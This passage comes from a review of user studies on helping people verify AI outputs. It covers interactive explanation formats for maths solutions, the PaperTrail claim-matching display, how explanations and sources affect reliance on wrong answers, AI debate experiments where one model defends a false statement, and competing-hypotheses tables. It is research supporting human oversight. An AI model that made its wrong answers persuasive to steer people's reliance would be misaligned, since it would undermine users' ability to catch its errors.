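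The closest evidence comes from a study of a different kind of graph. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 university students to check solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats, decided whether each was correct, and identified the faulty step if it was not. One format was a graph with a node for each quantity and lines for the operations connecting them, but no attack or support relations.

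| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The students found far more of the faulty steps with the graph than with plain text, a statistically significant difference. But accuracy did not differ significantly among the three interactive formats. All three had a summary of the problem and colour-coded quantities, so these features may have helped as much as the graph's lines and nodes did. No two formats differed significantly in the time students took.

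The students' preferences did not fully match their results. They were most satisfied with the graph, but found the pseudo-code most engaging and preferred the highlighted text for studying maths.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence because nine of every ten solutions contained an inserted error. A student who marked all ten as wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. The figures for faulty steps are more informative, because a student couldn't do well on them by rejecting everything. The paper also prints the same test statistic and p-value for accuracy, faulty steps and time. Identical results for three different measures are very unlikely, so at least two of these overall tests are probably misreported. The paper reports separate values for the comparisons between formats.

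The study included only one correct solution per student, so it provides little evidence about how often people reject sound reasoning. This matters for a system that is usually right, because a format that makes people more suspicious can help them catch more errors and still make their final decisions worse. Suppose the system gives 100 verdicts, 80 of them correct. If users fix half of the 20 wrong verdicts but overturn 15% of the correct ones, they correct 10 verdicts and introduce 12 new errors, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

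School maths is also an easier setting than the clinic's forecast, because every error was in the text on the screen.

### Displaying the evidence behind each claim

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested *PaperTrail*, a display closer to the decompose-then-verify method. It splits an AI answer and its source papers into claims, matches the two sets, and marks the answer's unsupported claims and the papers' claims that the answer left out.

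Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA were asked to improve two AI-written texts, a summary of four papers on Mars exploration and a defence of one of those papers. Each text was about 300 words long. Each participant used PaperTrail for one text and an ordinary display of source quotations for the other.

Participants trusted the language model less after using PaperTrail (an average of 3.68 out of 7) than after using the ordinary display (4.22), a statistically significant difference. But they did not edit the drafts more. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, the averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. They also rated PaperTrail as harder to use (4.48 compared with 5.05). Their confidence in their own work and the mental effort they reported hardly differed between the two displays.

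Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new display in a short session may have left participants with little attention for editing. Their measure of reliance also can't be used to judge whether the final texts were more accurate. A participant who corrected the only wrong number in a draft would count as relying almost completely on the draft, while one who rewrote accurate sentences would count as independent. The researchers did not count the errors that participants caught, and 26 participants are too few to rule out a modest change in editing.

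Simpler displays have had some success. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which highlighting text by the model's confidence helped people catch errors. They also cite an experiment in which marking uncertain words made people rely less on wrong answers. However, such measures often took extra time and did not reliably help people rely on right answers and reject wrong ones.

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people answered questions with help from a language model, with or without explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers whether those answers were right or wrong. When the model was wrong, the share of people who still answered correctly was:

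| What accompanied the model's answer | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|
| Sources only | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |
| Neither | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% |

Sources worked best. Participants who had them spent more time on the task, especially when the model's answer was wrong. Even with sources alone, more than two thirds of participants answered incorrectly when the model was wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the benefit.

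The explanations in this experiment were ordinary prose. An argument graph might have the same effect, because it also gives plausible reasons for a verdict. Unlike those explanations, it also includes reasons against the verdict, which might make people more careful.

### Reading both sides

Debate experiments provide some evidence on whether hearing the other side helps. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. They chose the one they thought was true, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and then chose again. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Five experiments with people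 had 507 participants in total.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In another experiment, judges could question a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, which could be the false one. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results suggest that reading opposing arguments helps people more than questioning a one-sided adviser does.

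Even after the improvement, the judges' accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also report a benefit on related questions that the debaters had not discussed, but accuracy there rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be due to chance. The best result came from combining several people's answers in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

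The judges read a transcript of three short turns from each debater, with no graph, scores or formula. The experiment supports showing people a case for each side, as ArgLLMs do, but it didn't test whether drawing the arguments as a graph adds anything. A fair test would give one group the transcript and another group the same arguments as a graph.

### Building the structure oneself

Argument mapping, in which people draw the reasons for and against a claim as a diagram, is older than language models. So is the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method from intelligence work that GroundWork adapts for comparing claims. The analyst puts rival explanations in columns and evidence in rows, records how each item bears on each explanation, and concentrates on the items that distinguish between them. For the clinic, with an invented second finding, the table might look like this:

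| Evidence | Reminders caused the fall | The fee caused the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments fell from 20% to 14% | Supports | Supports |
| Patients exempt from the fee missed as many appointments as before | Opposes | Supports |

The fall looks like strong evidence for reminders until the manager adds a column for the fee. She can then see that the fall supports both explanations equally, and that she needs evidence that distinguishes between them, like the second row. The method prompts her to look for rival explanations, but she still has to think of the fee or find it in a document.

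Evidence about people who build such structures applies only partly to people who receive them from a model. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an educational psychology study in which rebuilding arguments from Toulmin's parts improved people's critical thinking. Those people gained the skill through practice, and a manager who receives a finished graph gets much less practice. Better critical thinking is also a different outcome from more accurate decisions about particular cases.

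The consultant in Vink and colleagues' study raised the same concern, saying that they came to understand the documents by organising the material. If people benefit from a diagram because they draw it themselves, a system that draws it for them may save time but remove that benefit.

Building the structure automatically also introduces mistakes that a trial of the manual methods would not cover. In GroundWork, the model finds the evidence and marks which explanations each item supports, though the user can override these choices. If the model marked the second row as neutral, GroundWork would leave it out of the table, and the manager might never see the finding that distinguishes the two explanations.
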